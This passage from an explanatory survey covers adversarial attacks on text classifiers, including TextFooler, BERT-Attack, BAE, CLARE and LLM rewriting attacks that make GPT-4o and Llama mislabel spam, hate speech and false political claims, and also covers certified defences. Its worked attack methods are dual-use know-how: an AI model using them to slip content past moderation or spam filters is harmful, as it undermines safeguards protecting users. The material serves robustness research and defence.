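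The sentence check is also much stricter than its threshold of 0.5 suggests. Its similarity score is meant to be 1 minus the angle between the two sentence vectors divided by π, so a minimum of 0.5 would allow angles of up to 90 degrees and let almost anything through. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the released program leaves out the division by π. The limit is therefore 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.88.

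Two other settings also loosen the sentence check. In both the published algorithm and TextAttack's version, the check compares each new sentence with the latest altered version instead of the original, so several small changes in meaning can add up to a large one. TextAttack's version also compares only a 15-word window and skips the check for shorter texts. SNLI hypotheses average eight words, so if the original program also skipped short texts, most hypotheses were never checked.

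### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier on seven collections of text, using 1,000 examples from each collection. These are the results for BERT, the strongest of the three:

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
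| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Customer reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Entailment, image captions (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| Entailment, mixed sources (MultiNLI) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 86.6% on one-sentence reviews. The older networks did worse than BERT on reviews and news. On IMDB, TextFooler cut a recurrent network's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words, and a convolutional network's accuracy to 0.0% by changing 3.5%.

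The attack needed to change a smaller share of the words in longer reviews, perhaps because they contain more influential words to target. Six percent of a 215-word review is about 13 words, compared with three or four in a one-sentence review. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to text length, at five to eight queries per word for BERT. A commercial service that charges for each request would make attacking a long article expensive, and one that limits requests would make it harder.

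Fake-news detection was the task most resistant to the attack. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real. A person spreading false stories would need the second kind of error, so the average accuracy of 19.3% under attack probably overstates that threat.

### What each part contributes

To test the ranking step, Jin and colleagues let TextFooler pick words at random and change the same share of them.

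| BERT's accuracy | MR | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| Words changed in order of importance | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| Words changed at random | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |

Most of the damage therefore comes from finding the right words. Swapping a fifth of the words in a news story for near-synonyms at random lowers BERT's accuracy by only 13 points, while the same number of well-chosen swaps lowers it by 82. Random swaps still do some harm, especially in the short entailment sentences.

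They also removed the sentence check. BERT's accuracy on one-sentence reviews then fell further, from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average similarity between altered and original reviews fell from 0.65 to 0.58. In "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" with the check on and with "mise" with it off. In a sentence about computer-animated faces, "expressive" became "affective" with the check and "diction" without it. The replacements chosen with the check were better, but still not good. "Spot", for example, breaks the name of the television series *Melrose Place*.

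On SNLI, removing the check made almost no difference. Accuracy fell from 4.0% to 3.6%, and the average similarity from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the sentence encoder being less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences shorter than 20 words. The rule for short texts in TextAttack's version suggests a simpler explanation, that the check hardly ever ran on these sentences.

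### Comparison with the genetic attack

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack and changed fewer words. Against a recurrent network on IMDB reviews, TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of texts and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. On SNLI, TextFooler succeeded on 95.8% and changed 18.0%, while the genetic attack succeeded on 70.0% and changed 23.0%.

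These figures come from separate experiments. Jin and colleagues copied the genetic attack's numbers from Alzantot and colleagues, who had attacked a different entailment classifier. Alzantot and colleagues had cut their reviews to 100 words and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than a fifth of the words. The attacks also followed different rules, and Morris and colleagues later attributed TextFooler's lead to its more lenient constraints.

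*TextAttack* compares the two attacks more directly by running both against the same classifiers. The figures are attack success rates, with the share of words changed in brackets.

| Target | Genetic attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, IMDB | 73.0% (4.0%) | 100.0% (2.4%) |
| BERT, MR | 40.7% (19.1%) | 88.7% (18.7%) |
| BERT, IMDB | 46.7% (7.3%) | 100.0% (7.2%) |
| BERT, AG News | 18.1% (12.6%) | 79.5% (23.5%) |
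| BERT, SNLI | 74.9% (12.3%) | 96.3% (7.2%) |

TextFooler's results are mostly close to the original ones, but the genetic attack's success rate on IMDB is 24 points lower than Alzantot and colleagues reported. The library runs a faster variant with a stricter language-model filter. The filter compares how well each new word fits with how well the original word fit, so a series of swaps cannot gradually make the fit much worse. One change to a filter can therefore move a success rate by tens of points, and the rows do not show which attack searches better. The IMDB rows use only 100 reviews because some of the library's attacks would have needed more than four days for 1,000.

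### The original study with readers

Jin and colleagues wanted altered texts that fooled the classifier but that people would still give the same label, find the same in meaning, and find natural to read. They checked this on 100 one-sentence reviews altered to fool the recurrent network and 100 SNLI examples altered to fool BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers did each task, after passing a trial batch.

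| Measure | Film reviews (MR) | Entailment (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity to the original, 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grammar of originals, 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered texts, 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |

The judges rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). An average of 0.91 could mean that, of every 100 texts, they found 91 similar and 9 dissimilar, or 82 similar and 18 ambiguous. Judges could also rate a sentence as similar when a single changed word altered its claim. Later studies asked readers directly whether the changes preserved the meaning, and those readers rated TextFooler's texts much lower.

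The 85% agreement on SNLI means that the judges gave 15 of 100 altered pairs a different label from the original. In some of these the correct answer had probably changed, so the success rate may count some correct classifier answers as errors. Part of the disagreement is likely to be ordinary inconsistency, since the judges had to choose among three labels and some cases were unclear. Two judges and 100 texts per task are too few to separate changed answers from inconsistent judging.

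The researchers list three kinds of error in their own results:

- **Wrong sense of a word.** "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" and "testify" are related when they are about evidence, but not when someone is holding up a bag of cash.
- **Bad grammar.** "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". "Biking" can be a noun or a verb. The part-of-speech check in TextAttack's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which would allow this swap in any case.
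- **A change that matters for the task.** If the premise is about a kid with a red hat who is running, it implies "a kid is running". It does not imply "a girl is running", because the kid may be a boy. The correct label changes from entailment to neutral.

Replacing "kid" with "girl" would do little harm in a film review, since a character's sex rarely affects the verdict. Entailment depends on such details, so the same synonym list is less safe for that task. This may be one reason the judges' labels agreed less often on SNLI.

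### Transfer and adversarial training

Texts altered to fool one classifier sometimes fool another, so an attacker could prepare them on their own model and never query the target. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving each classifier the altered texts that had fooled the others. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on those texts, so a lower number means better transfer. "Other networks" are a convolutional and a recurrent network on IMDB, and two networks built for entailment, InferSent and ESIM, on SNLI.

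| Texts made to fool | Accuracy of the other networks | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 84.9% (recurrent) | 90.2% |
| Recurrent network, IMDB | 74.9% (convolutional) | 87.9% |
| BERT, IMDB | 84.1% (convolutional), 85.1% (recurrent) | – |
| InferSent, SNLI | 62.7% (ESIM) | 67.7% |
| ESIM, SNLI | 49.4% (InferSent) | 59.3% |
| BERT, SNLI | 58.2% (InferSent), 54.6% (ESIM) | – |

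Attacks transfer little between models on film reviews, and BERT is about as accurate on texts made to fool the convolutional network as on ordinary reviews. TextFooler stops at the first swap that changes the target's label, so its texts are changed just enough to fool that one model. All the classifiers do much worse on SNLI. They may share a weakness, or some of the swaps may have changed the correct answer, which would lower every model's measured accuracy.

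Jin and colleagues conclude that texts made to fool BERT transfer best, but their results support this for only one of the four other networks, ESIM.

All three research groups also added altered texts to the training data, with different results. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to their training set of 25,000. The new model classified almost all of the added reviews correctly but was as easy to attack as before. Ren and colleagues added up to 4,000 altered reviews, and their network became more accurate on both unaltered reviews and reviews altered by several attacks.

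Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on the altered texts that had fooled it. Its accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on one-sentence reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack also had to change more of the words in the reviews, 21.0% instead of 16.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same kind of reviews with five random starting points and found no significant gain in robustness.

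## Proofs against a fixed list of synonyms

TextFooler and the genetic attack try only a tiny fraction of the texts that their rules allow, so a classifier that withstands them may still fail against a better search. In 2019, two research groups instead fixed in advance which replacements each word may take, then tried to prove that no combination of those replacements changes the prediction. Like the limit ε for images, the list defines exactly which changes count as small.

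A program cannot prove robustness to a fixed list of synonyms by checking every combination, because there are too many. If each word of a ten-word sentence can take eight forms, the sentence has 8¹⁰, or 1,073,741,824, versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted the versions that their list allowed for film reviews on IMDB. The median review had 10³¹ versions, and one had 10²⁷¹.

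### Drawing a box around the synonyms

Interval bound propagation, a method first used on image classifiers, replaces checking all these combinations with one calculation on ranges. Suppose a word has three permitted forms, each represented by a vector of two numbers, x and y, and the network computes the score 2x − y.

| Form | x | y | Score 2x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
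| Second | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Third | 1.0 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Box around all three | 0.8 to 1.0 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

The lowest score in the box is 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, from the smallest x and the largest y. No form has both values, so the true minimum is higher, at 1.3. The box contains every form, so 1.1 is still a valid lower bound. If the classifier outputs "positive" for scores above 1.0, this bound proves that all three forms are positive. If the threshold is 1.2, all three are still positive, but the bound is too low to prove it. The method can therefore fail to certify some safe texts, though it never certifies an unsafe one.

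For a whole sentence, the program draws a box for each word and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer, and they get looser along the way. Suppose the next layer subtracts 2x from the score, which leaves −y, a number between −0.5 and 0.1. The program has only the ranges for the score (1.1 to 2.1) and x (0.8 to 1.0) and treats them as independent, so it gets a range of −0.9 to 0.5, more than twice as wide as the true one.

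### Training a network that a program can certify

Jia and colleagues took their lists of neighbouring words from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. That attack can replace the same word several times, and each swap can change which other swaps its language model allows. Jia and colleagues therefore fixed each word's list using the original text and allowed only one replacement per word. But they let the attacker change every word in the text, whereas Alzantot and colleagues had set a limit of a fifth or a quarter of the words.

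Bounds on an ordinary network are too loose to prove much, so the researchers trained networks to have tight ones. Training minimised a weighted sum of the usual loss and an upper bound on the loss that any permitted text could cause. It began with boxes shrunk almost to points and slowly enlarged them. The network also learned to transform the word vectors before the program drew the boxes, which brought most synonyms closer together. Without this step, the proofs covered at most 52.2% of reviews.

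They compared this with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training text. The table gives results for a convolutional network on IMDB and for a simple network that sums word vectors on SNLI, an entailment task.

| Task | Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB | Altered copies | 35.2% | 0.3% |
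| IMDB | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI | Altered copies | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true accuracy against every permitted text lies between the two figures in each row, because a stronger search could find errors the genetic attack missed and a tighter bound could prove more predictions robust. For the network trained with interval bounds on IMDB, the two figures differ by less than one percentage point. For the one trained on altered copies, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

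Obtaining the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The certified IMDB network scored only 86% on its own training reviews, and making it larger did not help. However, proofs for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

### A few synonyms or typing errors at a time

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limited the attacker to a few changes per text. Separate boxes around each word fit this limit poorly because they let every word change at once. For each output of the first layer, the researchers instead found the largest shift that any single change could cause and multiplied it by the number of changes allowed. Suppose the worst swap for each of five words lowers one of these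 outputs by 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Two swaps can lower it by at most 0.5. The method gives a bound of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, while boxes around all five words would give at least 0.9.

With so few changes, the researchers could also test every permitted version by brute force and learn the true accuracy. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 versions with up to three typos, if each letter can become one particular neighbour on the keyboard. These are the results for short film reviews with up to three typos or up to three synonyms from a paraphrase database:

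| Training | Typos: unaltered text | Typos: HotFlip | Typos: every version | Synonyms: unaltered text | Synonyms: HotFlip | Synonyms: every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

In tests with HotFlip alone, adversarial training protects against typos slightly better than interval bounds do. But the brute-force check shows that the adversarially trained network classifies every version correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences. HotFlip misses many harmful typos, such as "sern" for "seen", which changed the prediction for the sentence containing "a million times" from negative to positive.

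The two methods were nearly equal for synonyms, and the adversarially trained network was more accurate on unaltered text. A sentence had at most 5,136 versions with synonyms, compared with 1,436,026 with typos. A proof is most useful when the attacker has too many options to search exhaustively. The networks had only a few layers, and Huang and colleagues warned that the bounds would probably loosen in deeper networks.

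### Grouping words instead of bounding them

Jones and colleagues were able to use BERT, despite its many layers, by placing their defence against typos, Robust Encodings, in front of the classifier. It groups words so that the possible typos in a text produce only a few different inputs to the classifier. Running the classifier on all of these inputs gives an exact count of the texts that withstand every permitted attack, rather than a bound. Every permitted combination of typos produced the same input for 66% of one-sentence film reviews and 25% of examples in an entailment task.

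The choice of groups is a compromise between resisting typos and telling words apart. The safest rule puts any two words that could become the same typo into one group, but this can also join words that share no typo. "At" and "about" share none, but each shares one with "abet", so all three end up together and the classifier cannot tell them apart. Jones and colleagues therefore also built groups that separate common words, though a typo can then move a few rare words into a different group. These groups raised average accuracy on unaltered text from 72.7% to 76.1%, and guaranteed accuracy from 70.0% to 71.3%.

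The method works even better against jumbled letters. If the attacker can shuffle all the letters between a word's first and last, as in Belinkov and Bisk's middle-random errors, the guaranteed average accuracy is 81.4%. An ordinary BERT scored 15.7% when the attacker searched for harmful shuffles.

Jones and colleagues write that their framework extends easily to synonyms. Jia and colleagues had considered the simplest version, which merges all words connected by chains of neighbours into one group. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Splitting the long chains into smaller groups would avoid this, but some of the listed swaps would then change the classifier's input.

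### What the guarantee covers

A proof covers only the listed replacements, so it does not rule out attacks that use an unlisted synonym, add a word or rephrase the sentence. It also assumes that every listed replacement leaves the correct label unchanged, but later studies with human readers found that the listed words often differ in meaning from the words they replace.

In one negative review, for example, the genetic attack used Jia and colleagues' lists to change "some of the worst writing" to "some of the toughest writing" and a "really bad Christmas movie list" to a "really wicked" one. To be certified on this review, a classifier must label it negative with any of these words in place, so it can make little use of the difference between "bad" and "wicked". This is probably one reason certified networks are less accurate on ordinary reviews.

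### Voting over random synonyms

Jones and colleagues give three reasons why interval bounds do not work on BERT: a changed word can split into a different number of fragments, one of BERT's internal functions does not rise steadily with its input, and the bounds loosen with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds widen exponentially with depth and that they gave no usable result for BERT.

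*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, which needs only the classifier's outputs. The method collects a set of up to 100 similar words for each word in the text. It then creates thousands of random versions of the text, drawing each word from its set, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often.

The proof relies on the overlap between sets. If the attacker replaces "film" with "movie", the program draws from the set for "movie" instead. If the two sets have 98 of their 100 words in common, the swap can change any label's share of the votes by at most 2 percentage points. With ten such swaps, the maximum is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3 points. The attacker could move that many points from the leading label to the runner-up, so the guarantee holds if the lead is more than 37 points. With 30 such swaps, the lead would have to be more than 91 points.

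Long reviews can still pass because many words add nothing to this total. Some have no listed synonyms. Others belong to a group of linked synonyms small enough to fit entirely in the 100-word set, so every member has the same set.

Because the vote shares are estimates, Ye and colleagues used 5,000 random versions of each text to keep the risk of a false certificate at 1% or less. With two labels, allowing for sampling error adds about five points to the required lead. The method also runs the classifier 5,000 times per text, compared with two passes for interval bounds.

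On IMDB, the method certified 81.16% of reviews with a convolutional network and 87.35% with BERT. An ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. In the same test, Jia and colleagues' method certified 79.74%, compared with the 74.2% they had reported. Ye and colleagues used a different list of synonyms, defined as words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so certified accuracies from different studies are not directly comparable.

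The size of the sets matters a great deal, as these results for the convolutional network show:

| Words per set | Accuracy on unaltered text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger sets overlap more, but they also put more unrelated words into the random versions. The 2022 study on causal intervention criticises SAFER for linking unrelated words through chains of synonyms. In the study's experiments, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% while its robustness rose somewhat.

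### Guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Later work applies randomised smoothing to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) builds its random versions by masking some of the words and filling the gaps with words of similar meaning, which preserves more of the original text than SAFER does. The model must still run on every random version, which takes far more computation for a large language model than for BERT.

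Other recent work still certifies small networks against fixed lists. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) both define a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a set distance, much as Jia and colleagues did. Bouri and colleagues object that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, an assumption they call "often unrealistic in practice".

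Their method limits how fast each output can change as the word vectors move. In the toy example, the score 2x − y changes by at most 2 for each unit of x and 1 for each unit of y. Going from the first form to the second moves x by 0.1 and y by 0.3, so the score can change by at most 0.5. The 2025 method trains a network to keep these rates low, and S-GBT also penalises how quickly the rates vary. Bouri and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than the earlier method.

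They attribute the gain to tighter guarantees, but the formula they prove does not support that. It adds a second term to the earlier limit, although the rates in the first term already hold everywhere in the permitted region and are enough to limit the change. The extra term can only widen the bound, so any improvement must come from its effect on training. They derived the method for recurrent and convolutional networks, not for transformers.

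Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write that the verification of transformers "still remains at a very early stage". The main obstacle is attention, the step in which a transformer relates the words of a text to one another. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and flat bounds fit such products poorly. Liu and colleagues choose between two flat bounds for each product, or search for the best combination. They got tighter results than the previous best method on most of 1,400 tasks. They tested ten small models, including TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT.

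Some proofs replace the list of synonyms with a distance limit, as is done for images. They cover every vector within a distance ε of the original word's vector. Most of those vectors match no word, and the proofs do not cover a true synonym that lies farther away.

A guarantee can also cover character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, whose results on news stories appear above, scale each layer of a convolutional network so that one edit can change the classifier's scores by only a limited amount. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains how this limit gives a number of edits within which the prediction cannot change. Computing that number takes one pass through the network, which Abad Rocamora's team reports is 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

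A guarantee based on edit distance needs no synonym list, but edit distance ignores meaning. If a sentiment classifier is guaranteed to keep its label for "not worth seeing" after any one-character edit, it must give "now worth seeing" the same label, so it gets one of the two wrong.

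## Attacks written by language models, and attacks on them

A fixed list of synonyms gives the same replacements for a word wherever it appears, so it may replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor", an example from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020). *BAE* and other attacks from 2020 replaced the list with a language model that proposes words to suit the sentence. More recent attacks use a language model to rewrite the whole text, and language models used as classifiers have also become targets.

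### Fitting the sentence and keeping the meaning

A masked language model learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. BERT is one such model, and developers made the BERT classifiers described above by training copies of it further on labelled examples. An attacker can hide a word in a text and use the original BERT to find the most likely words to fill the gap.

A word that fits the gap may still change the meaning. Both "good" and "bad" are likely in "the food was ___", but swapping one for the other reverses the opinion. Attacks of this kind therefore need a separate test that the meaning is preserved, and their success rate depends heavily on how strict that test is.

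### BERT-Attack

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks the words of a text much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with a mask token instead of deleting it. It then works down the ranking, trying BERT's suggestions for each word until the label changes.

BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word without masking that word. With "I like the ___" as input, BERT could suggest "dog" as easily as "cat". With the full sentence "I like the cat", its predictions for the last position stay closer to "cat". Leaving the words unmasked also lets one run of BERT produce suggestions for every position. For sentiment tasks, the method removes known antonyms using counter-fitted vectors.

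BERT splits rare words into fragments, so the attack combines the suggestions for each fragment and uses BERT to rank the results by fluency. The attack takes 48 suggestions per position, according to correspondence with an author quoted in TextAttack's code. A two-fragment word therefore has 2,304 combinations, and a three-fragment word has 110,592.

The table compares the attack with TextFooler. The success rates are calculated from the accuracies the researchers report for BERT before and after each attack.

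| Texts | BERT-Attack: success rate | BERT-Attack: words changed | TextFooler: success rate | TextFooler: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 87.5% | 4.4% | 85.0% | 6.1% |
| Customer reviews (Yelp) | 94.7% | 4.1% | 93.1% | 12.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 88.7% | 15.4% | 86.7% | 22.0% |
| Entailment (SNLI), hypothesis altered | 91.7% | 12.4% | 95.5% | 18.5% |
| Entailment (MultiNLI), premise altered | 86.0% | 7.9% | 70.3% | 26.5% |

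BERT-Attack changes fewer words than TextFooler in every row, but the two attacks followed different rules. The BERT-Attack paper mentions a minimum sentence similarity without giving the value. Correspondence in TextAttack's code gives it as 0.4 to 0.7 for collections like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for those like MultiNLI. A cosine similarity of 0.2 allows an angle of 78 degrees between the two sentence vectors, so the filter cannot have rejected much on entailment. TextFooler's released program effectively required 0.88. TextAttack's own version of BERT-Attack uses 0.2 for all texts.

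Three annotators labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, IMDB and MultiNLI. Their majority label was correct for 91% of the original IMDB reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. The researchers attribute this drop to the words that a premise and hypothesis often share, since changing one of them makes the pair hard to judge. But an altered pair is not an adversarial example if readers can no longer give the original answer.

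The annotators also gave the texts a "semantic" score, which fell only from 4.1 to 3.9 on IMDB. The unaltered reviews also scored below 5, so the annotators were probably not comparing each text with its original.

Two published examples show how small swaps can matter. In one review, "highly recommend" became "inordinately recommend", which is still praise but suggests that the reviewer is overdoing it. In an entailment pair whose hypothesis was that all the rooms have balconies, the premise "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", and the classifier switched from the original label, contradiction, to neutral. Neutral is a defensible answer to both versions, because neither premise strictly rules out the hypothesis. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that BERT sometimes proposes antonyms or unrelated words.

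### BAE

Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, creates a gap in the text and uses BERT to generate 50 candidates to fill it. Its four versions replace an important word, insert a new word beside it, do one or the other, or do both. The altered text must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and a replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word. For sentiment tasks, BAE also filters out antonyms.

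These are the results against a BERT classifier on one-sentence film reviews, which it had labelled with 85.28% accuracy:

| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Success rate | Average sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 30.74% | 64.0% | 0.902 |
| BAE, replace | 44.05% | 48.3% | 0.871 |
| BAE, insert | 32.05% | 62.4% | 0.958 |
| BAE, replace or insert | 20.34% | 76.1% | 0.941 |
| BAE, replace and insert | 19.21% | 77.5% | 0.917 |

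BAE did worse than TextFooler when it used replacements alone. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest this is because the classifier is a copy of the model that proposes the words, so those words may not change the classifier's internal calculations much. Most of BAE's advantage comes from insertions.

Three annotators labelled 100 original reviews from each of three collections, mixed with altered versions that had fooled the classifier. They gave the correct sentiment for 90 to 96% of the originals, 84 to 85% of the texts with BAE's replacements, 79 to 84% of those with both kinds of edit, and 79 to 83% of TextFooler's texts. They also rated how likely each text was to be an original, from 1 (surely altered) to 5 (surely original). On two of the collections, originals averaged about 4.3, BAE's replacements 3.9, and TextFooler's texts 3.2 and 3.4. The annotators therefore found BAE's texts less suspicious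 than TextFooler's, but could still tell them from originals. They were not asked whether the edits preserved the meaning. In one example, "Our server was great" became "Our server was decent", which is still positive but weaker praise.

The sentence encoder gave texts with both replacements and insertions higher similarity scores than texts with replacements alone, but readers labelled the texts with both less accurately. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that the encoder is a poor substitute for human judgement. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a test on two sentences about a project, one calling it a complete success and the other a complete failure. The encoder gave the pair a cosine similarity of 0.82, which would pass BAE's minimum.

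Comparing individual words is a much stricter test. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that BAE's success rate falls close to zero when each replacement must also be similar to the original word. Later human ratings of BERT-Attack and BAE were much less favourable than those in the original studies.

### Inserting and merging words

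Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE, which can make three kinds of edit at any position:

- **Replace:** blank out one word and fill the gap, as when "fantastic" becomes "amazing".
- **Insert:** open a gap between two words and fill it, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend".
- **Merge:** blank out two neighbouring words and fill the gap with one, as when "cybersecurity chief" becomes "chief" or "consultant".

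CLARE considers a new word only if a masked language model rates it as likely and the Universal Sentence Encoder scores the 15 words around the edit as similar enough to the original. From these words, it picks the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. It keeps the most damaging of the three edits at each position, then applies the edits, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes. BERT-Attack and BAE choose a position before choosing the new word, whereas CLARE ranks positions by the effect of the finished edit.

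On AG News, CLARE fooled BERT on 79.1% of stories while changing 6.1% of the words. Under the same kind of similarity check, BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% and TextFooler on 56.1%. Both of these attacks had succeeded on more than 86% in the earlier comparison. One likely reason for the lower rates is that the similarity check was stricter this time. Li, Zhang and colleagues also kept punctuation in the texts, which they found makes classifiers harder to fool.

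They then removed each of CLARE's checks in turn. Without the similarity check, its success rate rose only from 79.1% to 82.4%. Without the language model's check on likely words, the rate rose to 95.7%, but the texts became far less fluent. Insertions alone succeeded on 68.1% of stories, replacements alone on 66.7%, and merges alone on 47.2%.

An insertion keeps every original word, yet it can change the meaning as much as a replacement. In one published entailment example, a character eagerly says a magic word, "but nothing happened". CLARE changed this to "but nothing unexpected happened". The original suggests that the spell failed, while the new version suggests that everything went as planned. The hypothesis is that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. The classifier changed its answer from neutral to contradiction, and a reader might do the same.

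Five online workers compared CLARE's and TextFooler's versions of each of 300 news stories. They judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56% of responses and TextFooler's in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. The comparison shows which attack stayed closer to the original, but not whether either preserved its meaning. The instructions also told workers to ignore differences in names and numbers, even though names may be what an attack changes. In one baseball report, CLARE turned "LOS ANGELES" into "Milwaukee NEXT".

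Workers chose the correct topic for 68% of CLARE's stories, 70% of TextFooler's and 71% of the originals. Topics such as business and technology overlap, which probably explains the low figure for the originals. This ambiguity makes label agreement a weak test of the attacks on this task.

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, designed a filter for the problem of "good" and "bad". Their attack replaces whole phrases, and they train a masked language model further on the texts of each class. A new phrase passes only if it is at least as likely under the original class as under any other. Suppose the attack wants to replace "great" in a positive review. If "good" has a probability of 0.20 under the positive class and 0.05 under the negative, the ratio is 4, and it passes. If "bad" has 0.02 and 0.25, the ratio is 0.08, and it fails.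 (These numbers are invented.)

Lei and colleagues report that readers agreed with the original labels more often for their attack than for the others they tested, including TextFooler and CLARE. The filter protects the label but can still let the meaning change. For example, "cheap" could replace "great" in a restaurant review if positive reviewers use it more often.

### Rewriting the whole text

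A language model that follows instructions can rewrite a whole text, so an attacker no longer needs to choose words one by one. Sultana and colleagues built two such attacks on GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. Both date from 2024. The models classified text from a description of the task, without special training.

In the more elaborate attack, Dynamic Deceptor, one language model plays several parts:

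1. It explains why the target gave the text its label.
2. It turns that explanation into specific advice on how to rewrite the text.
3. It rewrites the text according to the advice.
4. It scores the similarity of the new text to the original from 1 to 10.

The attack succeeds if the target's label changes and the similarity score reaches 7 for GPT-4o or 6 for Llama. Otherwise the results are used in the next round, up to a limit of eight rounds. The simpler attack, Static Deceptor, omits the explanation and the tailored advice. The attacker sees only the target's label. Attacking one text with the dynamic version costs about 7 cents with GPT-4o.

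Sultana and colleagues selected 100 texts for each task, and 300 for the second spam collection, and attacked those that the target had labelled correctly. These are the attack success rates:

| Texts | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama, dynamic | Llama, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
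| Severely toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A language model, rather than human readers, judged whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning. Llama was an unreliable judge. When the researchers inspected the texts, they found that many of the static attack's successes on spam were short fragments of the original that Llama had still scored highly. They recommend using GPT-4o instead.

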